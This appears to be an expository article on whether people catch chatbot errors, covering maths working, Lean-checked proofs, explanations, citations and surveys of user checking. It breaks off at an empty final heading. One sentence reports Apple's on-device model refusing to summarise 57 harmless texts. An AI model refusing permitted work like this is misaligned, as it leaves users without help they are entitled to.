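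Readers can miss more errors from a more accurate model if its errors are harder to spot. Suppose an old model is wrong 20% of the time and readers catch 80% of its errors, so they miss 4 per 100 answers. If a new model is wrong only 5% of the time but readers catch just 10% of its errors, they miss 4.5. Something similar may have happened with real models on GSM8K. Tulu made 11.8 errors per 100 answers, of which raters missed between 2.7 and 5.8, while Grok-4 made 7.3, of which they missed between 3.7 and 6.8. The ranges overlap, so raters may have missed more errors from Grok-4 even though it was more accurate. With Tulu's preference training, the range of missed errors fell from between 4.4 and 9.7 to between 3.1 and 7.1.

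Overall, better models left readers with fewer missed errors in these tests, even when the errors were harder to see. But the improvement was much smaller than the gain in accuracy. Qwen3 made about a fifth as many errors as Llama4-Maverick on MATH500, yet a reader of either would have missed about 2 errors per 100 answers. Someone who never checks answers would get the full benefit of Qwen3's extra accuracy.

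Reading the working is also much less useful with Qwen3. A reader would find an error in roughly 1 in 13 answers from Llama4-Maverick, but in at most 1 in 280 from Qwen3. Anyone who wants fewer than 2 errors per 100 answers therefore needs a different kind of check.

### Rewriting the working

Zhu and colleagues tried to make errors easier to see by having a language model rewrite the steps of a solution without changing the final answer. Three of the rewrites changed only the style, by numbering the steps, making the language more formal or cutting repetition. All three lowered v_bal on GSM8K for each of the three small models, by 0.015 to 0.080, but had small, mixed effects on MATH500.

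The researchers based these rewrites partly on the maze experiments, where people caught more errors when checking took less effort. But language models don't get bored or weigh effort against reward as people do, so they may be the wrong raters for testing whether a clearer layout helps.

Making uncertain answers sound uncertain didn't help much either. The researchers took the answers each model was least confident in and rewrote them in hesitant language. The gains were mostly below 0.02, and rewriting every answer this way worked about as well. The models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

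In the rewriting method that worked on mathematics, a language model compared each answer with several others to the same question, noted where they disagreed, and rewrote the working to point out the doubtful steps. This raised v_bal for all three small models, by 0.024 to 0.083. For Tulu on GSM8K, among the wrong answers that raters had accepted without the working, the share they caught rose from 0.424 to 0.606. The method didn't reliably help with factual questions, where Zhu and colleagues needed a stronger model to check each claim.

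They didn't try this on any of the models whose errors were hardest to see. It may help less with those models, because comparison can't reveal an error that a model makes the same way every time.

Users can do a rough check themselves by asking the same question in several separate chats. If a problem has only one right answer and the chats disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, the answer may still be wrong.

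### Checking a calculation

The students in the human study had to rely on inspection. With a calculator they could have redone the arithmetic, which takes less than a minute for many everyday calculations. But redoing it doesn't expose a mistake in method if the calculations are correct.

Suppose a bill comes to £60 including 20% tax, and a user asks a chatbot how much of that is tax. The chatbot answers £12, because 20% of £60 is £12. That multiplication is correct, so checking it on a calculator won't reveal the error. The tax is actually £10, because the 20% applies to the price before tax. The user can catch the error by putting the answer back into the question. If the tax were £12, the price before tax would be £48, and 20% of £48 is £9.60. If the tax is £10, the price before tax is £50, and 20% of £50 is £10.

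Putting the answer back into the question is a better check than following the chatbot's steps, because it doesn't depend on the chatbot's method. The user only needs to know what a solution has to satisfy, not how to solve the problem. People had the same advantage when they followed a line through a maze.

Checking a mathematical answer may show that it is correct without showing that it is complete. A chatbot might say that the solutions of x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0 are 1 and 2. Both pass when the user puts them into the equation, since 1 − 6 + 11 − 6 = 0 and 8 − 24 + 22 − 6 = 0. But 3 is also a solution, and testing 1 and 2 won't reveal it. Here the user could plot the curve, or know that an equation of this kind has at most three solutions and look for a third. Often only a proof can show that nothing is missing.

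### Proofs that a computer checks

Reading a long proof is slow even for specialists, and a single wrong sign can invalidate the proof. Mathematicians can avoid some of this work by writing the proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks that each step follows from the ones before. The software rejects a proof with a gap, however convincing it looks.

The error rate matters less when Lean checks the proofs. If a model gets 95 out of 100 proofs wrong and Lean rejects all 95, the user loses only computing time, because the other five are still valid. Few cases better support the strong claim that users need to know about verifiability instead of accuracy.

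On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs and warned that some of the others could contain errors. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

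OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing 722 (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that figure counts only known errors, so, as with invented court cases, it isn't an error rate.

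Even when Lean accepts a proof, a person still has to decide whether the formal statement says what it should. Lean checks the statement exactly as written, including any conditions. It accepts this one:

```lean
theorem strange (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = n + 1 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The first line claims that if a whole number n is less than 0, then n equals n + 1. In Lean, `Nat` means the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and none of them is less than 0. The claim is true because it applies to no number, but that also makes it useless. The problem is easy to see in a statement this short. In research mathematics, a statement may depend on pages of definitions, and a condition that rules out the interesting cases is much harder to notice. Checking the statement still takes much less work than checking the proof, because the statement is usually far shorter.

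The Lean version may also differ from the manuscript, so a reader who relies on the manuscript has to know whether Lean checked the same claim or a weaker one. Mint adds that independent mathematicians must still assess the assumptions and importance of the results. OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group hasn't endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

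A correct proof may also be useless to other mathematicians if they can't follow it. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarises an article by Melissa Lee, whose senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a journal reviewer. Lee also asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. That answer is no better as evidence than the assurance Schwartz got that his invented case was real.

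A person with some technical skill could run Lean on a finished proof without understanding the mathematics, but judging whether the formal statement matches the problem takes someone who knows the subject and can read Lean.

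## Factual answers with and without explanations and sources

To catch an error in a factual answer, such as the year a museum opened, users have to know enough to doubt it or look it up. They can't check the year by putting it back into the question, and no software can check a statement about the world as Lean checks a proof. A chatbot can give an answer alone, explain it, or link to web pages that should support it. Experiments show that explanations and links change how many errors people catch, and that explanations often lead them to catch fewer.

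### A bare answer

Apple supplies a small language model that runs on users' devices and that developers can build into their apps. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) asked whether a user, or a developer without much money, could tell when this model is wrong. They collected 3,019 short answers to which the model had given a confidence score of at least 80 out of 100. Of these, 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. The wrong ones included 108 answers to questions with a false premise, such as questions about something that doesn't exist.

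The researchers then measured 15 features visible to users, including an answer's length, readability, hedging words, specificity and stated confidence. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, to predict from these features whether an answer was right.

The classifier had an AUROC of 0.55, and a more complex version had one of 0.57. The AUROC is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect classifier would score 1. The stated confidence was no help because it averaged almost 99 out of 100.

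The first classifier did slightly better than chance, with a 95% interval of 0.525 to 0.571, so Pandey and colleagues go slightly too far in calling the result statistically indistinguishable from chance. Their test does show that its score is below 0.60, the minimum they had set for a useful filter.

The audit showed that the style of an answer gave almost no clue to whether it was right. It had no human readers, so it did not measure how many errors people would miss. Unlike the classifier, a person can also use what they know about the subject.

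Pandey and colleagues think the lack of visible clues to an error matters more than the other faults they found, because users can tolerate an error they recognise. But about 72% of these confident answers were wrong, and anyone who knew that wouldn't use the model for facts, even if the errors were easy to spot. Missing clues would matter more in a chatbot that was wrong 2% of the time, because its users would have little reason to check.

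The Apple model has about 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, so it is far smaller than the models behind the main chatbots. Those are more accurate, often search the web, and write longer answers that may contradict themselves. The same test on three other small models gave scores of 0.54 (Google's Gemma), 0.59 and 0.64, so the strength of the clues varies even among models of similar size. Pandey and colleagues say that the Apple model's errors were harder to detect than any other's, but Gemma's score is slightly lower than the Apple model's. They also report that signals in the written reasoning of large models didn't work on the Apple model. The figures for the Apple model don't predict how a large chatbot would do on the same test.

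Asking the same question several times was a much better way to detect errors than examining a single answer. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and measured how well they agreed. This agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 for the best signal from a single answer.

They then built a filter that showed an answer only if the five samples agreed closely enough. On 103 factual questions, the published percentages work out as follows:

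| | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Nothing shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| Filter | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The filter removed 54 of the 59 errors, but also 20 of the 44 right answers, and about one in six of the remaining answers was wrong. It worked better on questions with a false premise, where it cut the share of confident invented answers from 75% to 2.6%. Users can do a rough version of this check by asking the same question in separate chats, which would have exposed the invented birthdays of Adam Kalai.

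### Adding an explanation

Most chatbots explain their answers without being asked. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such explanations help people decide if a claim is true. The experiment used GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. That model is now long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it compared explanations with the evidence they were based on.

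The claims came from a collection of statements that people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool others. Eighty people in five groups each judged 20 claims, half true and half false. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs a search program found, and a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation. A fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and a fifth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. ChatGPT had the same ten paragraphs and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

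The table gives the share of claims that people judged correctly. The researchers split the claims by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict, and did so for every group, including those who never saw the explanation.

| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% | not given |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
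| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | not given |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. This was partly because the claims ChatGPT got wrong were harder, since the group with no help also did worse on them. Compared with that group, a wrong explanation lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points and a right one raised it by 26. The paragraphs helped with both sets of claims, though only slightly with the harder ones.

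People who rejected a wrong explanation usually had to find the fault in the explanation itself. About 41% of the reasons they gave were that it contradicted itself. For example, the American judge Charles Evans Hughes did die in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but ChatGPT called this claim false and then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. A wrong but consistent explanation would have given readers no such clue. People who also had the paragraphs mostly relied on those when they caught an error.

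Over all the claims, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the paragraphs. The near tie depends on how often ChatGPT was right. If p is the share of claims on which the explanation is right, people with explanations judge

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

of the claims correctly, and people with paragraphs judge

0.79p + 0.54(1 − p).

Once ChatGPT is right more than about 70% of the time, people judge more claims correctly with its explanations than with paragraphs of evidence. If it were right 95% of the time, they would judge 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with paragraphs, and explanations would take them less than half as long. They would still miss more of its errors with explanations, because they would follow about two-thirds of its wrong verdicts. Someone who wants the most right answers in the least time should therefore read the explanation if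 the chatbot is usually right, but someone who must avoid a particular mistake should read the evidence. To choose between them, a user needs to know the chatbot's error rate and how well each kind of help exposes errors.

The threshold is very rough because each group had only 16 people. It also depends on the assumption that they would judge a more accurate chatbot's explanations in the same way.

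### The whole document, passages or an explanation

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with a newer model and 162 people, and found that explanations made people miss more errors. The participants checked facts that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found.

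Each person saw 15 answers, of which 30% were wrong on average. The model's real answers were all accurate, so the researchers told it to write some that were plausible but incorrect. For example, it said that a study in Scotland took place in Alberta, Canada. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording was closest to the answer, and the last saw an explanation written by a language model.

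The researchers report how many answers people judged correctly and how many they accepted, and these two figures give the share of errors they caught. People who accept an answer either accept a right one, which is a correct judgment, or a wrong one, which isn't. With 30% wrong answers and a detection probability of d, accuracy minus acceptance is

0.3d − 0.3(1 − d) = 0.3(2d − 1).

For people with the whole article, accuracy was 14.2 points above acceptance, which makes d about 74%. The last three rows of this table come from the same calculation:

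| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected, per 100 answers | 6 | 11 | 1 |

The difference in the groups' overall accuracy wasn't statistically significant, but people with explanations accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people with paragraphs. They offset this by almost never rejecting a right answer. Ordinary accuracy doesn't show this difference, which is why Zhu and colleagues gave errors half the weight in v_bal, their score for mathematical working.

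People who saw the three paragraphs caught the most errors but also rejected the most right answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm an answer. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens when users reject a right answer. If they just look the fact up, they lose a minute or two.

The experiment probably exaggerates the harm that an AI's second opinion would do. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But they had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected. The explanations were closer to a chatbot defending its own answer than to an independent check. Participants who saw these explanations trusted them no more than other participants trusted the article or the paragraphs. But they trusted the AI that had produced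 the answers more, at 5.4 on a 7-point scale compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in those groups.

These results fit Fok and Weld's theory that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer. Readers can confirm that a study took place in Scotland from a paragraph of the article, but if they have only an explanation written to support "Alberta", they have to take the AI's word for it.

### Adding links

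Many chatbots now attach links to their answers, which should make the answers easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how links and explanations affect people's judgment. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first reply was wrong 13 times, and in 9 of those cases the person ended up agreeing with it. Inviting people to try follow-up prompts, such as "explain step by step", changed hardly any answers. People who did better often had a source to look at. One participant was working out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size, and the participant discovered this only by checking the sources.

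In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. They didn't know that Theta was wrong on half of the questions. Theta's replies came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water.

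| Theta's reply included | People right when Theta was right | People right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The figures in the last column are low partly because the true answers to the questions were surprising, so the differences between the rows are more informative. Links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, while explanations made them more likely to accept both. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of their protection against accepting wrong answers.

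People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil was followed by figures of 213 million out of about 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those that had a consistent one. Most people still accepted the answers with contradictory explanations, although they could have noticed the contradictions without outside knowledge.

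When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link got 37.0% of the answers right, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but opened none. Those who opened a link were still wrong about 63% of the time, although the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They may have skimmed, or opened a page that didn't settle the question. The 13-point difference may also partly reflect the kind of person who opens links, since people chose for themselves whether to open them.

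Links also made people more confident in wrong answers, raising their average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 when the answers had no explanation. Several participants said that an answer with sources seemed more credible.

### Whether the links support the answer

Kim and colleagues point out that broken or irrelevant links might do harm. Outside the laboratory, links often fail to support the text they accompany. The same problem arises when a lawyer cites a real court case that doesn't support the argument, and in both cases the source's existence can hide the problem.

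The most widely reported figures concern Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above some search results. At the New York Times's request, the AI company Oumi entered questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA test into Google Search. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91% of the 1,609 overviews Oumi could assess gave the right answer. Only 39% were right and had every claim supported by the passages they cited. Another 52% were right but included at least one claim that those passages didn't support.

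Oumi also compared 158 questions before and after Google moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3:

| Share of all 158 overviews | Gemini 2, late 2025 | Gemini 3, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Right, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Right, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |

Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the New York Times article, reports that the share of right answers with an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. In Oumi's own chart, those figures are shares of all the overviews. Among the right answers alone, the share rose from about 42% to 60%.

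In this comparison, accuracy improved while verifiability got worse. Gemini 3 gave about half as many wrong answers, which helps people who read the overview and move on. But people who want to confirm everything through the links can do so for 38% of its overviews, down from 52%. Oumi counted an overview as unsupported if any one of its claims failed, so many unsupported claims may be side details, and the links may still support the fact the user asked about.

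There are other reasons to treat the figures with caution. Oumi sells tools for building AI models, and it used its own AI model to judge whether the passages supported the claims. Its staff checked that model's judgments by hand on only 25 accurate overviews. The model was also given only the passage Google had highlighted on each page, so support elsewhere on the page wouldn't have counted. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model failed in a preliminary test, so error rates on it are higher than they would be on ordinary questions.

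Other measurements range widely. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 AI Overviews on medical questions and found that the cited page supported 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements that could be tested. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. The study used an Oumi model as judge, so it doesn't independently confirm Webb's figures. By contrast, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, cites a study by Xu and colleagues that classed only about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported.

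Part of the gap probably comes from what counts as support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI research agents on unsolved biomedical questions. Of their 4,649 citations to papers that exist, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. The agents' success rate is therefore 84.1% if partial support counts and 37.4% if it doesn't. The results also depend on which AI model judges the citations, since a second model put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. The study found no sign that wrong citations were more common in answers that were otherwise poorly grounded, so readers can't treat a well-grounded answer as evidence that its citations are correct.

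A claim without a supporting citation may still be true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traced chatbots' claims to the pages behind them. Some claims were supported by pages that the chatbot had found in its search but never cited, so the user had no link to the evidence. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims scored 3.33 for factuality, only slightly below the 3.47 for claims supported by their own citations.

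Even a claim that its source supports can be false. The technology journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post claiming that he had won a hot-dog-eating championship, which he had made up. A day later, Google's AI ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the championship, according to the Miami Herald reprint. Anyone who checked the answer against its source would have found that they agreed. Such a check reveals an error only if the source doesn't contain the same error, and a user may need some knowledge of the subject to judge that.

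Sometimes a link does expose the error at once. The same article describes a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview said there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a link to a news story headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death". But when another question asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview said 1987 instead of 1986, and its three links didn't settle the matter. One didn't mention the date, another was vague, and the third, a Wikipedia page, gave both years, so a user who opened all three would have learned only that the date was uncertain.

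The number of links in an answer doesn't show how accurate it is either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on questions about the news and told them to cite their sources. Depending on the model, 85% to 98% of replies had at least one link, but the researchers found that giving links was not associated with accuracy.

### How often people open the links

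People can catch an error through a link only if they open it, and most don't. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked a panel of Google users and found that only 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on one of the overview's sources. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session on a page with an overview (26% compared with 16%).

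That 1% covers all kinds of searches, including many where nobody would bother to check, and people may have confirmed some answers in other ways. Rates are higher in studies where people know they are being watched. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants using ChatGPT rested the pointer on about 22% of its references, which can bring up a preview, and clicked on about 12%. They did both less often on the other chatbots. In Kim and colleagues' online experiment, people opened a link for about 26% of the answers with links, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the same researchers asked people to think aloud over video, the rate was about 64%.

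Links therefore help users catch far fewer errors than they could. If a user opens the links under one answer in ten, and half the pages they open would settle the question, they will catch at most 5% of errors through the links. Better links could raise that limit to 10%, while opening the links under every answer would raise it to 50%.

The benefit of opening a link also depends on the error rate. If a chatbot is wrong 9% of the time, a user who opens the links under every answer will find no error 91 times out of 100, even if the linked pages are perfect. Checking may be worthwhile for a question about medicine but not for one about a wrestler, so a low click rate isn't in itself evidence that people are careless.

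### What a summary leaves out

Links and passages help people check what an answer contains, but not what it leaves out. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot to summarize a 12-page rental contract. The summary could correctly state the rent, deposit and notice period but omit that the contract renews for a year unless the tenant cancels by March. The tenant could find every statement in the contract, but nothing in the summary would suggest that a clause is missing.

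Someone who knows that rental contracts often renew automatically might notice that the summary doesn't mention renewal and search the document for "renew", which takes seconds. Someone who doesn't know this would have to read the contract to find the omission, which removes most of the benefit of having a summary. The same problem arose when the answer to the equation left out the third solution.

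Common measures of summary quality miss this kind of error too. Pandey and colleagues had Apple's model summarise 310 texts, including emails and news stories. Another language model judged 86.2% of the summaries to be grounded, meaning that the source supported what they said. This was the best result among the four small models tested. However, a summary consisting of one true sentence would pass this test, however much it left out. The Apple model also refused to summarise 57 of the texts, all of them harmless. Users would notice a refusal at once, but they couldn't tell from a summary whether it had left out something important.

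Omissions are harder to measure, because someone must first decide what a good summary has to include, and that depends on the reader. A contract's renewal date matters to a tenant but perhaps not to a surveyor.

Irons and colleagues provide some indirect evidence in a further analysis that separated short answers, such as where a study happened, from lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal or the recommended actions. For short answers, the kind of help made no reliable difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article judged more accurately than people with an AI explanation. They also did somewhat better than people with three paragraphs, but that difference could be chance. One possible explanation is that readers need the whole text to see whether a list is right.

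But the wrong answers in that experiment were false, not incomplete. For example, one wrong answer listed logging, road traffic and feral pigs as the threats to a bird, when the threats in the article were predators and changing spring weather. A reader could reject that answer after finding one paragraph about predators. If the answer had included predators but left out the weather, the same paragraph would have seemed to confirm it.

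Like summaries, passages can be incomplete. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which people given selected passages were faster than people who searched the full text, but missed more of the important information. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten Wikipedia paragraphs contained all the evidence needed for only 81.5% of the claims. A short extract is good for checking whether a stated fact is true, but a reader needs the original document to check whether anything is missing.

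## A survey of who checks chatbot answers

A link, a calculator or a legal database exposes an error only if somebody uses it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 1,503 people in the United States whether they check what generative AI gives them, and why. Generative AI systems, including chatbots, produce new text, images or video. The researchers work at Google and at the research institute of the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public-service advertising.

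The survey ran online from 8 to 14 May 2025, with a sample that matched the census on age, gender, race, region and income. About 63% of respondents used generative AI at least rarely, 26% knew of it but didn't use it, and 11% were unfamiliar with it.

Most people knew that these systems make mistakes. About 70% said the systems make them at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. Users and non-users gave similar answers.

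The researchers then asked people to describe in their own words whether, why and how they check the results. They received 951 answers, almost exactly the number of respondents who use generative AI (950), and kept 890 as relevant:

| What people wrote | Share of the 890 |
|---|---|
| They check at least sometimes | 75% |
| They check rarely or never | 24% |
| They compare the results with other sources | 25% |
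| They check if something looks suspicious | 11% |

The 75% is therefore a share of people who use AI, and equals about 45% of the whole sample. The last two figures are probably low, because respondents didn't have to list everything they do. Even so, only about a third of the people who said they check mentioned comparing the answer with anything else. Others may have meant that they read it over, and some said they check the grammar or tone.

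### Waiting for something to look wrong

The 11% who check when something looks suspicious include people who watch for results that are "absurd" or contradict what they already know. Kelley and colleagues warn that these users may not check output whose only errors are hard to detect.

A user catches an error this way only if the wrong answer looks suspicious, which has probability s, and the external check then exposes the error, which has probability d. The user therefore catches a share sd of the errors, and even a perfect check can't raise that share above s. A lawyer who looks up only the citations that seem odd will miss most invented cases, because invented citations look normal.

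Some right answers look suspicious too. If f is the chance of that and e is the error rate, the user checks a share

es + (1 − e)f

of all answers. Suspicion is a better guide than picking answers at random only if s is larger than f.

*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If a chatbot were wrong 5% of the time and an equally perceptive user checked only the answers they doubted, the user would check about 12% of the answers and catch at most 44% of the errors. Checking the same number at random would catch only about 12% of the errors. Checking doubtful answers would therefore work much better than checking at random, but it would still miss more than half of the errors, even for a user as perceptive as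 these experts, whose task was to judge the AI.

Most chatbot users know less about the subject and aren't looking for errors. In Pandey and colleagues' audit of Apple's model, the style of an answer gave almost no clue to whether it was right, so s and f would be nearly equal for a reader who had only style to go on.

### Reasons for not checking

Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents didn't check because they used AI only for entertainment or other unimportant tasks. That is sensible, since a missed error does them little harm. Others didn't check because they trusted the AI. Several of them had checked at first and stopped once the answers seemed reliable, and some thought the AI must be right because it has access to the whole internet.

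A third group felt that checking defeats the purpose. One person wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." This objection is strongest for simple facts. If finding a museum's opening year takes a minute and confirming the chatbot's answer takes just as long, a person who always confirms it saves no time by asking the chatbot. The objection is much weaker for a long program that takes days to write and an hour to test. Kelley and colleagues don't report how many people gave each reason.

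Even people who have learned about hallucinations may skip quick checks. In *Emerging trends*, Church (2024) describes a homework assignment for his master's students in language technology, who had discussed hallucinations at length in class. Several of them cited the same nonexistent survey article, with a link that led to an unrelated paper. One student wrote that Sir Robert Peel's Conservatives governed Britain during the First Opium War, when they were in opposition. Opening the link or searching for Peel's dates would have exposed these errors. Church concludes that "fact-checking and web search are too much trouble", though he regrets not asking for fact-checking more explicitly.

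### Reactions to warnings

Kelley and colleagues also tested possible notices and explanations about AI. Respondents marked words they liked or found helpful with one highlighter and words they disliked or found unhelpful with another. The researchers then divided the number of people who liked each phrase by the number who disliked it.

In a short notice of the kind that appears beside an AI answer, "AI can make mistakes" had a ratio of likes to dislikes of about 1.5, while "Verify the results" had about 4. Among people who marked the phrases, about 60% liked the warning and 80% liked the advice. Similar wording in a longer explanation had ratios of about 1.4 and 3.9. Kelley and colleagues write that people did not like reminders about mistakes, but a ratio of 1.5 suggests they were lukewarm. Kelley and colleagues also recommend telling users that the models keep improving, which respondents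 liked. Google sells these models, so it has an interest in that message.

A popular phrase may not change what people do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people use AI advice, describes a randomised trial in which medical students saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The warning had no detectable effect on how closely they followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Kelley and colleagues didn't test whether "Verify the results" would do better.

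When the researchers asked what else people wanted to know, some asked how to verify results quickly and easily. Others asked about accuracy, specifically how often AI is wrong and which kinds of answer are more reliable.

### What people say and what they do

The review separates doubting an answer, checking it, and relying on it, which studies often confuse. It also distinguishes trying to check from succeeding. Kelley and colleagues' survey measured doubt and self-reported attempts to check, so it can't show how many errors people caught.

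*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 study in which about 300 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own through a special website and rated their trust in the answers. For 197 of them, the answers came with one or five numbered citations, and the site recorded when they moved the pointer over one to see the web address. This is a very light check, since an address shows only where the information might have come from.

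People trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random from other people's questions. They gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or they may have seen an irrelevant web address when they checked.

Other studies concern links in general. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) asked people in six countries about the AI answers they see in search results. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports a British survey for a publishers' trade body, which has an interest in showing that people don't click. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the browsing records of 900 American adults, which covered nearly 69,000 searches in March 2025, according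 to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*.

| Source | What people said or did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | Users who say they check at least sometimes | 75% |
| Reuters Institute | People who say they always or often click links in AI search answers | 33% |
| Reeves | ChatGPT users who say they click through to links | about 25% |
| Ding and colleagues | People who looked at a citation at least once | 42% |
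| Ding and colleagues | Answers with citations that people checked | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Google searches with an AI summary that led to a click on one of its sources | 1% |

Part of the gap between the surveys and the records comes from what they count. Ding and colleagues' 42% and 10% describe the same people, but 42% is the share of people who ever checked an answer, and 10% is the share of answers they checked. Similarly, if 75% of users check one answer in ten, they check only 7.5% of all answers, although all of them can truthfully say that they sometimes check.

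This doesn't explain the whole gap. If the 33% who say they always or often click did so for only half of the AI answers they saw, they alone would produce a click rate of about 16%, far above the 1% that Pew found. The two studies covered different countries, but people probably also overstate how often they click.

The records miss checks that people make elsewhere, and many of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they check with a search engine. The records also include clicks made for other reasons. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, 44% of chatbot users who click through to sources say they do it to verify facts.

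People may not check a chatbot's answers even when asked to judge their accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 12 students were asked to evaluate the answers of nine chatbots. They rarely used the references, and mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

People who do check an answer don't always catch the mistake. When Kim and colleagues watched people use ChatGPT, those who checked sources for a wrong answer ended up with the right one 7 times and kept ChatGPT's mistake 4 times. That is a detection rate of about 64%, based on only 11 cases.

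### Fewer visible errors, less checking

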